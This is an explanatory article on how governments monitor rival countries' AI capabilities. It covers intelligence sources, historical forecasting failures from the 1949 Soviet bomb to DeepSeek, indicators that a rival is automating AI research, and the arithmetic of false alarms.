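# How governments monitor foreign AI capabilities in peacetime

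## What is peacetime monitoring of foreign AI, and why do governments do it?

Peacetime monitoring of foreign artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's continuous collection and analysis of information about a rival country's AI before any particular emergency arises. Governments mainly watch frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. They also track the researchers, money, data and compute (processing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres) that go into those models. They try to learn who uses the finished systems, especially whether a rival's armed forces and spies do.

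Governments have to monitor foreign AI continuously because their assessments go out of date. In July 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, third in the world. The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that the model had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

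Governments do three other things about AI that are easy to confuse with monitoring. One is regulating AI at home. A regulator has legal authority over companies in its own country and can demand documents or fine a firm that refuses. American officials have no such authority over Moonshot AI, so they must rely on what the company publishes or collect information without its help.

Monitoring also differs from verifying an agreement, where the rival consents to the checks. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how verification would work under a hypothetical treaty that capped the compute in any one training run. States would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and accept hardware checks on what the chips were doing. As a last resort, they would switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Each side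 would have to convince the other that it had hidden nothing. Monitoring doesn't need the rival's consent, so it gives weaker assurance. The two can still support each other. For example, Barnett suggests that intelligence agencies might look for secret training spread across many small sites.

The last is responding to an emergency, which starts with an event such as an attack by a foreign AI system. A government may then compel its own companies to reveal far more than usual. A task force can handle the event and disband, but monitoring needs a standing body, meaning a permanent office with its own staff, budget and mandate, because its value in an emergency comes from what the staff have already learned.

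### Where the information comes from

Intelligence services sort their sources by how information reaches them. Human sources are people who report secretly from inside a company, laboratory or ministry. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications, the speciality of the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain. Imagery, mostly from satellites, can show a data centre being built, and financial records can show who paid for the chips inside it. Open-source intelligence comes from public information, including research papers, patents, government purchasing notices, job advertisements and the released models themselves. Diplomats call a state's own remote collection, such as satellites and interception, "national technical means". It works without the rival's cooperation.

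Public sources can reveal a surprising amount about military matters. Researchers at Recorded Future, a private threat-intelligence company, found an October 2024 patent application in which a Chinese ordnance academy proposed to train a military model on several kinds of intelligence. They also found military purchasing records that showed Chinese companies adopting models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, within weeks of the models attracting worldwide interest in January 2025. But the researchers often could not tell what the military wanted its AI models and servers for, NZ Herald reported in *The name is Bot, James Bot*, and China had spent the previous two years tightening control over such information. Public records tend to leave out purpose and intention, so agencies turn to secret sources to find them.

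Monitoring runs in a cycle. It begins with a requirement, which is a question from a decision-maker, such as whether Chinese developers could train a much larger model next year with the chips they have. Managers then assign collection, which might include satellite passes over building sites, a search of company filings and a question for a human source. Analysts compare the results, judge how reliable each one is and write an assessment with a stated level of confidence. The cycle ends with a practice called indications and warning, in which analysts choose observable signs in advance, such as a burst of chip purchases or a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing, and alert decision-makers when those signs appear. The alert usually raises new questions, which start the cycle again.

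### The decisions that monitoring serves

Governments use this monitoring most directly to set export controls. The United States and its partners restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. To decide which chips to restrict, officials have to estimate what Chinese developers could do with and without a given chip. *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from the Senate Intelligence Committee, describes a provision that would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it. As of August 2026, this was a committee's bill and had not become law.

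Governments also monitor foreign AI for defence. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American systems since 2024, according to the agencies' advisory, which Defense One covered in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Such public warnings help American developers spot and block distillation. They also affect how analysts judge Chinese progress, because a model trained partly on American outputs is weaker evidence of what its makers could do alone. Military planners need longer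 notice than companies do, because armed forces take years to buy equipment and retrain around a new threat.

Monitoring also affects how cautious a government thinks it can be at home. Barnett argues that a state which slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. The size of that risk depends on the capability lag, the time between one country's best model reaching a level of performance and another country's best model matching it. In mid-2026, public estimates of China's lag ranged from about three months to about seven, as The Cipher Brief reported in *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. If Washington asked American developers for three extra months of testing before a release, they would keep more than half of a seven-month lead but lose all of a three-month one. This calculation is crude, because a rival that depends on distillation may itself slow down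 when American releases do. A government that overrates its rival may skip safeguards it had time for, while one that underrates its rival may delay long enough to lose its lead.

Governments also use their findings in diplomacy. A government that learns something about a rival's AI has to decide whether to use it quietly, raise it in private or publish it. In an April 2026 memo to the heads of federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American models. Axios noted in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the accusation could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing.

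### The 2021 proposal for continuous measurement

The best-known general case for this kind of work came from outside the intelligence world, from Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they argued that governments were learning about AI by consulting experts from time to time, which was too slow and haphazard. They distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time so that policymakers learn of changes.

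They wanted governments to measure both AI already in use and capabilities still being developed. For AI in use, they proposed regularly running audits like a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed between demographic groups. For capabilities in development, governments could count research papers by field and country, follow scores on benchmarks (standard tests that researchers share), and track the inputs to progress, including datasets, funding and compute. They saw compute as an early signal. Research had shown that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more of it, so a large concentration of compute indicates who is likely to build a highly capable system.

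Most of their examples concerned domestic policy, such as bias or funding for medical AI, and comparing countries was one of six uses they listed. But the method can also be applied to foreign AI. They suggested, for instance, that a jump in published work on AI for cyber attack could prompt a government to spend more on cyber defence, and that reasoning applies wherever the researchers live.

Whittlestone and Clark argued against leaving the measurement of AI to companies, even though companies know their own systems best. The gap between what companies and governments knew would widen, they warned, so new products would catch officials by surprise and governments would pass hurried, badly informed laws. Industry would also fund its own measurement schemes, built around narrow commercial interests. Universities and think tanks were already publishing comparisons of national AI strength,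 but they lacked a government's access to data and some of them might not last.

Whittlestone and Clark's paper proposes that governments examine commercially available AI, with no more access than an ordinary customer has. This restriction matters a good deal for foreign AI because it excludes internal models, which a developer uses itself but has not released. Carlos Perez, a security specialist at the firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates such models and that "we have limited visibility into their true capabilities", so the real gap in capabilities could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Customer access also reveals little about how a foreign army uses AI.

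Whittlestone and Clark allowed for secrecy in one area, the monitoring of security-relevant AI. They thought governments could learn much about it from open research and code, but that some of the monitoring would naturally rely on classified data that only governments hold. Some might also involve confidential exchanges between industry and government about emerging threats.

Governments have since built parts of this, with more emphasis on security than the paper gave it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests released Chinese models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models. The US intelligence law for fiscal year 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2025) includes a section on a strategy for coordinating and sharing intelligence about critical and emerging technologies. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies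 to compare their own adoption of AI regularly with that of competitors such as China, as Hindustan Times reported in *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The confidential exchange with industry is less developed. The Senate's 2026 bill would start a three-year pilot in which an NSA centre shares threat information with frontier developers. Whittlestone and Clark's greatest fear was a measurement office that never quite connects to the officials who need its results, and the existence of these bodies and orders does not show whether governments have avoided that.

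### Who watches whom

The best-documented case is US monitoring of China, but China also monitors the United States. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, as grave risks to China's critical information infrastructure because they can find flaws in software. The Egyptian outlet Shorouk News carried the account in *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, from an Agence France-Presse report. David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that China also tries to acquire technology, through cyber espionage, human sources, academic collaboration and investment, according to Mangalorean's report *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. Trump said on Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us", as quoted in Gulf News's *US agency breaches raise alarm*.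 Britain and the European Union also monitor foreign AI, but there is less public documentation of their work.

The main public statement of what American intelligence agencies think is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies, released it on 18 March 2026. ODNI's central judgement is that China is "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. China is spreading the use of AI at scale, at home and abroad, and draws on a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships. ODNI also reported that Beijing is speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI.

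This judgement is more limited than it may sound. ODNI ranked China as the "most capable competitor" but did not say how far it trails the United States. The 2030 date is China's own goal, and ODNI did not forecast whether China will meet it. The AI section is about a page long and names no Chinese company or model. The main point was not new either. ODNI had already written in the 2025 edition that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, in wording that Dawn quoted in *China poses top military cyber threat to US*. But AI takes up far more of the 2026 report than of the previous two, as Defense One observed in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), although the report now barely covers AI in disinformation and election interference.

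ODNI offers policymakers more in a classified setting, and outsiders have to infer the rest from indirect evidence. The government disclosed that it requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, but the breakdown is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to monitoring foreign AI. Laws are more informative than budgets because their section headings show what Congress wants done, though seldom whether agencies are already doing it. Legislators write most of these bills in private, and even the funding of open-source intelligence is unclear enough that the House's 2026 bill would make agencies clarify it, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

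The remaining evidence is what current and former insiders choose to say. Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that DeepSeek's release of a world-class model in January 2025 caught the agencies "off guard". He said they had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and that their penetration of Chinese technology companies was still quite low. Warner sees classified reporting, so his view is worth considering. But he was also pressing the agencies to do more, and they could not have publicly answered him by listing their sources.

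## How have governments misjudged a rival's technology before?

American agencies misjudged rivals' technology long before DeepSeek. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, believed the Soviet Union had deployed missiles that it had not, and concluded that Iraq had weapons programmes that invading troops never found. The government has declassified many of the Cold War files, so historians can compare what analysts wrote with what the Soviet Union was doing.

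### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traced the forecast to October 1946, when analysts with very little evidence gave a range of 1950 to 1953. Over the next three years, they refined the forecast mostly by favouring 1953, the end of the range further from the actual date.

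The analysts' main mistake concerned uranium. Soviet secrecy had cut off direct evidence of bomb work, so they reasoned from the supply of ore, which they thought they could measure. Pre-war geological surveys showed no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had taken control of the main foreign sources, and Western export controls restricted processing equipment. In mid-1947 the analysts believed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. They applied the American timetable and put a Soviet bomb at least three years away. They overlooked several Soviet advantages, including captured German scientists, the knowledge that a bomb could work, and espionage. Espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr (2009), who edits declassified nuclear records at the National Security Archive, a research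 group in Washington.

The CIA underestimated the Soviet uranium programme in the late 1940s despite having good evidence of its size. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Analysts calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But they also calculated that known Soviet ore reserves could not support such a large programme, and they trusted the ore figure even after shipping papers showed the calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant. In fact, the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

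A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed these ore estimates for the failure. He faulted the analysts rather than the collectors. Steury found that the analysts' office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, whose members came from the State Department, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, had to agree on a date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and it reported every six months. A State Department official wrote that its estimate dated 1 July 1949 was the first in which reliable intelligence supported what had been educated guesses. The committee had proof of a large programme to make heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need, and signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. Taking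 the plant into account, it set the earliest possible date at mid-1950 but kept mid-1953 as the most probable.

A separate organisation detected the test. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered the air forces to build a system for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The office that ran it, known as AFOAT-1, fitted weather planes on routine flights over the North Pacific with filter papers to collect the radioactive debris that an explosion in the open air releases into the wind. On 3 September 1949 a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that read 85 counts a minute. AFOAT-1 had lowered its alert threshold from 100 counts to 50 only a month before, according to Northrup and Rock, who described the operation in the CIA's internal journal in 1966. A second filter from the same plane read 153.

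AFOAT-1's staff doubted the result at first. All 111 previous alerts had come from natural causes, and a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test. They still sent out more planes, which collected over 500 radioactive samples in two weeks. Laboratories used the proportions of different isotopes in the debris to date the explosion. An expert panel confirmed the finding, and President Truman announced it on 23 September.

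Meanwhile, the service nearly lost its funding. Officials had already cut its requested budget from $30 million to $6 million. In mid-September, with samples still arriving, a Defense Department research board ordered the service to stop spending, and the board's chairman had to be persuaded to reverse the order.

At a congressional hearing in October, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months. That was true only of the earliest date the agency had thought possible, which was about ten months after the test. The date it had thought most probable was almost four years after it. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) puts the error at five years or more, but the memorandum it cites also gives mid-1953 as the most probable date.

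### The missile gap

American analysts made the opposite mistake about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In December 1957 the Director of Central Intelligence estimated that the Soviet programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. By the 1960 presidential campaign, the American press was crediting the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers while the United States had none, as an intelligence veteran recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. John Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, blamed the Eisenhower administration for this "missile gap".

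According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, officials calculated the gap by comparing the missiles the United States planned to build with those they expected the Soviets to build. If they overestimated Soviet production, the gap grew even if the Soviets had deployed nothing new.

Air Force intelligence defended a high estimate of Soviet missile launchers longer than most. Its chief recorded a dissent in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), arguing that the Soviets had probably had about 50 operational launchers in mid-1961. He reasoned that their first ICBM had been ready to deploy for more than 18 months, that test firings were continuing, and that they could adapt a type of launch pad already in the field. He also took aggressive Soviet foreign policy as a sign of a large missile force. He was inferring the size of the force from Soviet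 capability and behavior. According to Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, new estimates that year showed President Kennedy that the missile gap was a myth.

Satellites let analysts look for the launchers themselves. The early launch sites were large and fixed, so photographs of the Soviet interior could show where they were and, after enough coverage, rule out other areas. A CIA (1975) history called the original problem an "information gap" and credited spies and intercepted communications, as well as photography, with closing it in late 1961.

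The analysts' longer-range forecast was much better. In 1961 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 operational launchers by mid-1964. A later American estimate, published by the State Department, put the number for that date at 205 to 235. American officials were right that the Soviets would build a large missile force, but many expected it several years too early.

### Iraq, 2002

In 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was still running programmes for weapons of mass destruction, despite United Nations (UN) resolutions against them. After the invasion, American forces found no evidence of such programmes. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the agencies reached their view because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, had a record of deceiving outsiders about them, and had repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors.

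All of this was evidence of how Saddam behaved, but analysts used it to judge what weapons he had. Their reasoning was also hard to disprove, because analysts who assume that a government is hiding weapons can take an inspection that finds nothing as a sign that it hides them well. AI monitoring has the same problem. A Chinese laboratory that stops publishing may be concealing a breakthrough, or it may have nothing worth publishing. Analysts can guard against this error by deciding in advance what evidence would make them lower their estimate.

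### DeepSeek, 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, in January 2025. The company claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's comparable model, o1, on several benchmarks, and that its models had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many American AI developers.

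Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of the competition. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's progress challenged this assessment. DeepSeek was the first developer outside the United States to reproduce OpenAI's advance in reasoning, but that alone does not show how many months behind it was. Four to six months was also a short lead, so officials could have had a fair estimate of it and still not expected a Chinese company to close it.

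There were also public signs. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, noted that Chinese media had been profiling DeepSeek since its founding in 2023. The profiles described its large new office and its ambition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about the company several times. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, ran China's largest "computing voucher" scheme, which reimbursed AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for compute.

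These signs are weaker evidence than they seem in hindsight. Many start-ups get flattering profiles and rent big offices, and the vouchers pointed to a city full of AI companies rather than to DeepSeek in particular. The signs gave analysts a good reason to look more closely at the company, but no one could have predicted from them how good R1 would be.

Senator Warner's complaint about weak penetration of Chinese technology companies points to a failure to collect intelligence. A source inside DeepSeek could have reported R1's test results before the model's release, or what the company really spent. But the government could have learned without a spy that DeepSeek was a serious developer. V3 was public weeks before R1, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

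The surprise over DeepSeek may have been a failure of analysis. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that DeepSeek shocked American policymakers because they had assumed China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. If analysts also expected export controls on chips to keep Chinese developers well behind, they had a reason to discount DeepSeek, just as their predecessors had discounted the calcium from Bitterfeld because they believed the Soviets were short of ore.

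DeepSeek may also have received too little attention. The Cipher Brief's article argues that the agencies still devoted most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats, and DeepSeek was a commercial company owned by a hedge fund. Langan Riekhof and Lin also note that decision-makers may be surprised despite a warning if it came too early, seemed improbable or did not suit their agenda.

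Outsiders can't settle this because they don't know what classified reports said before January 2025. An analyst may have described DeepSeek's progress accurately in a report that few officials read. Officials' surprise shows that any warning failed to change their expectations, but not whether anyone wrote one. The public evidence fits a failure of analysis or attention better than a simple lack of information. That evidence is thin, though, and Warner may have had classified reasons to emphasise collection.

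### What carries over to AI

In 1949 the United States learned of the Soviet nuclear test quickly because AFOAT-1 flew its planes whether or not analysts expected a bomb. An AI monitoring body could work the same way by testing every major foreign model when it appears, including those from companies that analysts consider unimportant. It would need funding that survives long periods without a discovery, since AFOAT-1 had 111 false alarms and almost lost its funding just as it detected the test.

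Forecasters need a different safeguard. They could write down the assumption that most limits their estimate, such as the supply of ore in 1947 or of advanced chips today, and reconsider it whenever good evidence conflicts with it. Assuming the worst about a rival would not have been enough. The committee's July 1949 estimate already allowed for military planners' wish to be on the safe side, and the date it gave was still too late, while pessimism about Soviet missiles led to warnings of a missile gap that did not exist. AI forecasters can check their work more often than nuclear analysts, who had a single first test to predict. Chinese developers release new models every few months, so a permanent office could record its predictions and learn whether it tends to guess too high or too low.

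AI capabilities are harder to detect than nuclear tests. An atomic explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that crosses borders, and scientists can tell from it what happened and roughly when, but a model's capability leaves no such trace. Outsiders can sometimes observe the chips and electricity used to train a large model, but these indicate how much effort a developer is making rather than how well the model works. DeepSeek's claim to have built a strong model cheaply, if true, shows how misleading these inputs can be. There is also no single event to watch for, as there is with a bomb test, because a model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at planning a military operation, and its developer can improve it after release. Analysts can't count models as they counted missile launchers either, because a developer can copy a finished model onto any suitable computers.

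AI can be easier to monitor than nuclear weapons because some developers release their models. DeepSeek published R1 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters, and government testers have since examined its models directly. American scientists had no such access to the Soviet bomb. But if DeepSeek had kept R1 for its own use or for the Chinese government, the model would not have produced anything like the radioactive debris that filter paper collected over the Pacific after the Soviet test.

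## What does a government need to know about a rival's AI?

A rival's strongest model may never leave its developer's data centres, so a government has to learn about it partly from the developer's chips, people and money. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". Agencies have to turn this broad recommendation into specific questions. They keep those questions secret, but public proposals suggest the subjects below.

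| Subject | Why it matters | How fast it changes | How visible it is from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of released models | Shows what the rival can already do, and often what anyone who downloads the model can do | Weeks to months | High, because testers can run the models |
| Capability of internal models | The rival's best models may be ones it has not released | Weeks to months | Low |
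| Compute and chip supply | Limits how large a model the rival can train and how many copies it can run | Months to years | High for big data centres, low for smuggled chips |
| Electricity | Limits how many chips the rival can switch on | Years | High |
| Key researchers | A fairly small group of people can advance the frontier | Months | Moderate, through papers and job profiles |
| Methods | Better methods get more capability from the same chips | Months | Moderate if published, otherwise low |
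| Automation of AI research | AI systems that do the work of improving AI could speed up progress in everything else | Uncertain, possibly months | Low |
| Military and intelligence use | Turns a capable model into a threat | Years for armed forces, less for cyber operations | Mixed, since purchasing records rarely reveal the purpose |
| Protection of models against theft | Determines whether other states or criminals could obtain the rival's best model | Months to years | Low |
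| Leaders' intentions | Affect how the rival will use its AI and what risks it will take | Slowly in published plans, suddenly in private decisions | High for plans, low for decisions |

Slow-moving subjects such as electricity supply can give early notice. A change in China's electricity grid can shape the competition in frontier models years before a test score does, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). But chips and electricity only set a limit on what a rival could do, and the limit rises as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 next year at the low end of the range and fewer than 2,000 at the high end. Even an accurate count of chips is therefore hard to interpret without some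 knowledge of the rival's methods.

A government can track a rival's researchers more easily than its methods. Barnett notes that so few people can meaningfully advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Finished models are much easier to hide and to steal. The parameters of the top open-weight models, for example, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If a Chinese developer guards its internal models badly, the US government has to worry about anyone who might steal them, as well as about the Chinese government.

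American officials lack some of this information even about their own companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reported in August 2026 that US law barely requires developers to disclose how far their internal models surpass their released ones, or how much of their research is now done by AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, adds that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and the government is trying to catch up. An analyst who has never seen what automated research looks like inside an American company will find it hard to recognise in a Chinese one. IFP suggests that intelligence agencies hire private AI specialists to help interpret what they collect.

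### Does a lead in models make a country more powerful?

A country can have the best AI model and still use AI less effectively than its rival. JPMorganChase's analysts think the US government is betting on the most capable models, while China's is betting on spreading cheaper, "good enough" ones through its economy and abroad. China may not have chosen this approach freely, since Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' priorities partly to constraints on their industry, as well as to government policy.

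The Cipher Brief called a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn a new model into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. Under its Pentagon contract, for example, OpenAI provides models only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build them into weapons, sensors or field equipment, and an enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war. The Cipher Brief also cited a Stanford ranking that put the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28 percent, against 61 percent for Singapore. Those figures describe the civilian economy, so they are weak evidence about military adoption.

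If this argument is right, a government should spend less effort comparing test scores and more finding out who uses a rival's AI. Recorded Future (2025) advised the United States and its allies to monitor signs of diffusion such as applications and patents. Military orders and exercises would reveal more, but patents are easier to find than accounts of how a headquarters used a model.

The argument is weaker for cyber attack, where an agency can use a new model without re-equipping an army. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, a country eight months ahead would have roughly three times its rival's capability. It would have at most eight months to repair its software before the rival caught up.

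A small lead could also grow if AI takes over AI research. China's 2017 AI plan lists a "first mover advantage" as a goal. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) took this to imply an ever-widening gap between the leader and everyone else, because AI might build better versions of itself. Many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, day and night, and each improvement could make the next one easier to find.

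Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country is six months ahead of its rival and that automating research triples the pace of progress. In the six months between the leader automating its research and the rival doing the same, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eighteen, so the gap in capability triples. But if the rival then follows the same path, it is still six months behind on the calendar, and an estimate of its lag in months would not show the change. The calendar lead would grow only if the leader had something the rival could not copy, such as enough chips to run many more automated researchers.

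The evidence for any such acceleration is mixed. IFP found that Anthropic's recent Mythos models were on a higher trend of capability growth in the company's own tests, while the independent research group Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR, which tests how well AI systems complete long tasks, estimates with a simple model that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP cautions that even this might only keep progress at its present rate, because data could run short and gains in areas with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts disagree sharply about how far automation could go.

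Armies have long been slow to adopt new technology, but nobody has yet seen automated research widen one country's lead over another. For the next few years, adoption is probably a better guide than research progress to what a rival can do with AI. But a large enough jump in research could make better integration irrelevant. Outsiders can see very little of how a rival does its research, so analysts have good reason to set up a warning system for such a jump before one happens.

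### From questions to warnings

Indications and warning starts with a threshold, meaning a development serious enough to require a decision. For automated research, one threshold might be that AI agents at a Chinese developer complete most week-long research projects without human help. Analysts then choose signs they could observe as the rival approaches that point. They also decide in advance which officials to tell, how soon, and what actions those officials will consider.

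Choosing a threshold for action is hard even with good data. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much AI contributes to their research, but neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out. The Institute for Progress wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines that attach an action to each threshold. The guidelines would apply to American companies, but intelligence agencies could adapt them.

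Hannas and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, built a prototype "watchboard" to monitor Chinese AI from public sources. They planned for it to track 100 to 200 search terms, including the names of selected scientists. Another researcher had dropped Xiamen University from his survey of programmes aiming at general AI, but in early searches the team found a revived AI institute there and 93 papers that Xiamen researchers had written with the technology company Tencent. The team didn't find a major programme, but concluded that the university was moving back towards general AI.

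They missed a similar development in Wuhan. In 2020 they listed Chinese government grants for research linking AI and the brain, which averaged about $118,000 in 2018. They treated a $10.2 million grant to a Wuhan professor as an outlier and left it out of their totals. They also missed the large AI computing centre that the city opened in May 2021. They didn't notice how much AI research Wuhan was producing until mid-2021, when they ranked institutions by published papers.

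A preset rule, such as "investigate any grant more than ten times the average", would have led analysts to Wuhan about a year earlier, but they might not have learned much about the frontier. The Wuhan grant paid for brain mapping, while DeepSeek reached the frontier with language models. A ranking of institutions by journal papers is also unlikely to include a start-up owned by a hedge fund, like DeepSeek.

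Officials also need to prepare to receive warnings and act on them. IFP proposes giving analysts in several agencies access to all the raw intercepts and human reporting on Chinese technology, so that they can warn senior leaders of imminent risks. Egan and colleagues recommend planning for AI emergencies so that the government can act quickly. A plan for responding to a warning about automated research might begin with faster repairs to critical software.

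### Signs that a rival is automating AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of automation and its effects, designed mainly for companies to track themselves. An outsider would need a source inside the company for several of them, such as how researchers spend their day or which actions AI systems may take without approval, but could at least estimate three others.

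- **More compute goes to internal use.** Automated researchers run on the developer's own chips, so automation could shift compute towards running models internally. Analysts might see a developer's data centres grow much faster than its public services. The company could also be training a larger model or preparing a product.
- **The research staff shrinks while spending on chips rises.** Public professional profiles reveal some hiring trends. But headcount can fall because funding has dried up, and it may rise until late in the process, since people become more valuable while AI still needs them for part of the work.
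- **Efficiency jumps and keeps improving.** Each new model would need much less compute than the last to reach the same score. Better data can produce the same pattern, as can distillation from American models. The wide range of estimates for normal progress, from 3 to 60 times a year, also makes an abnormal jump hard to recognise.

Chan and colleagues argue that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and that analysts should consider several together.

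### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival makes a hidden leap in automated research in 5% of years, and that an indicator fires in 80% of those years and 10% of the others. Over 1,000 years, 50 would contain a leap. The indicator would fire in 40 of those 50 years and in 95 of the 950 without a leap, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be right.

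Years without a leap are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. The indicator is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of a leap from 5% to 30%, and a year without an alarm lowers it to about 1%. A 30% chance easily justifies another satellite pass or a question to a human source, but it would be a poor basis for abandoning safety tests at home. AFOAT-1 could tolerate 111 false alarms partly because it could check an alert by sending up more planes.

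Adding indicators improves the odds if their errors are independent. The table below gives each indicator the same invented rates as before.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Leaps caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 quiet years | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator fires | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two out of two fire | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
| At least two out of three fire | about 45 | about 27 | 63% |
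| Three out of three fire | about 26 | about 1 | 96% |

If analysts raise an alarm only when all three indicators are positive, they get almost no false alarms but miss nearly half of the leaps. If they require only two of the three, they catch more leaps than they would with a single indicator, with less than a third of the false alarms.

These gains depend on the indicators being wrong for different reasons. A developer that cut staff to pay for chips would have a smaller headcount and a higher share of spending on compute, even if it had automated nothing. Analysts who treated those as two separate signs of automation would be counting one event twice. If two indicators always raised alarms together, an alarm from both would be right only 30% of the time, the same as an alarm from one. It helps to draw indicators from different kinds of source, such as satellite images, hiring records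 and tests of released models, partly because a rival trying to deceive analysts would have to falsify all of them.

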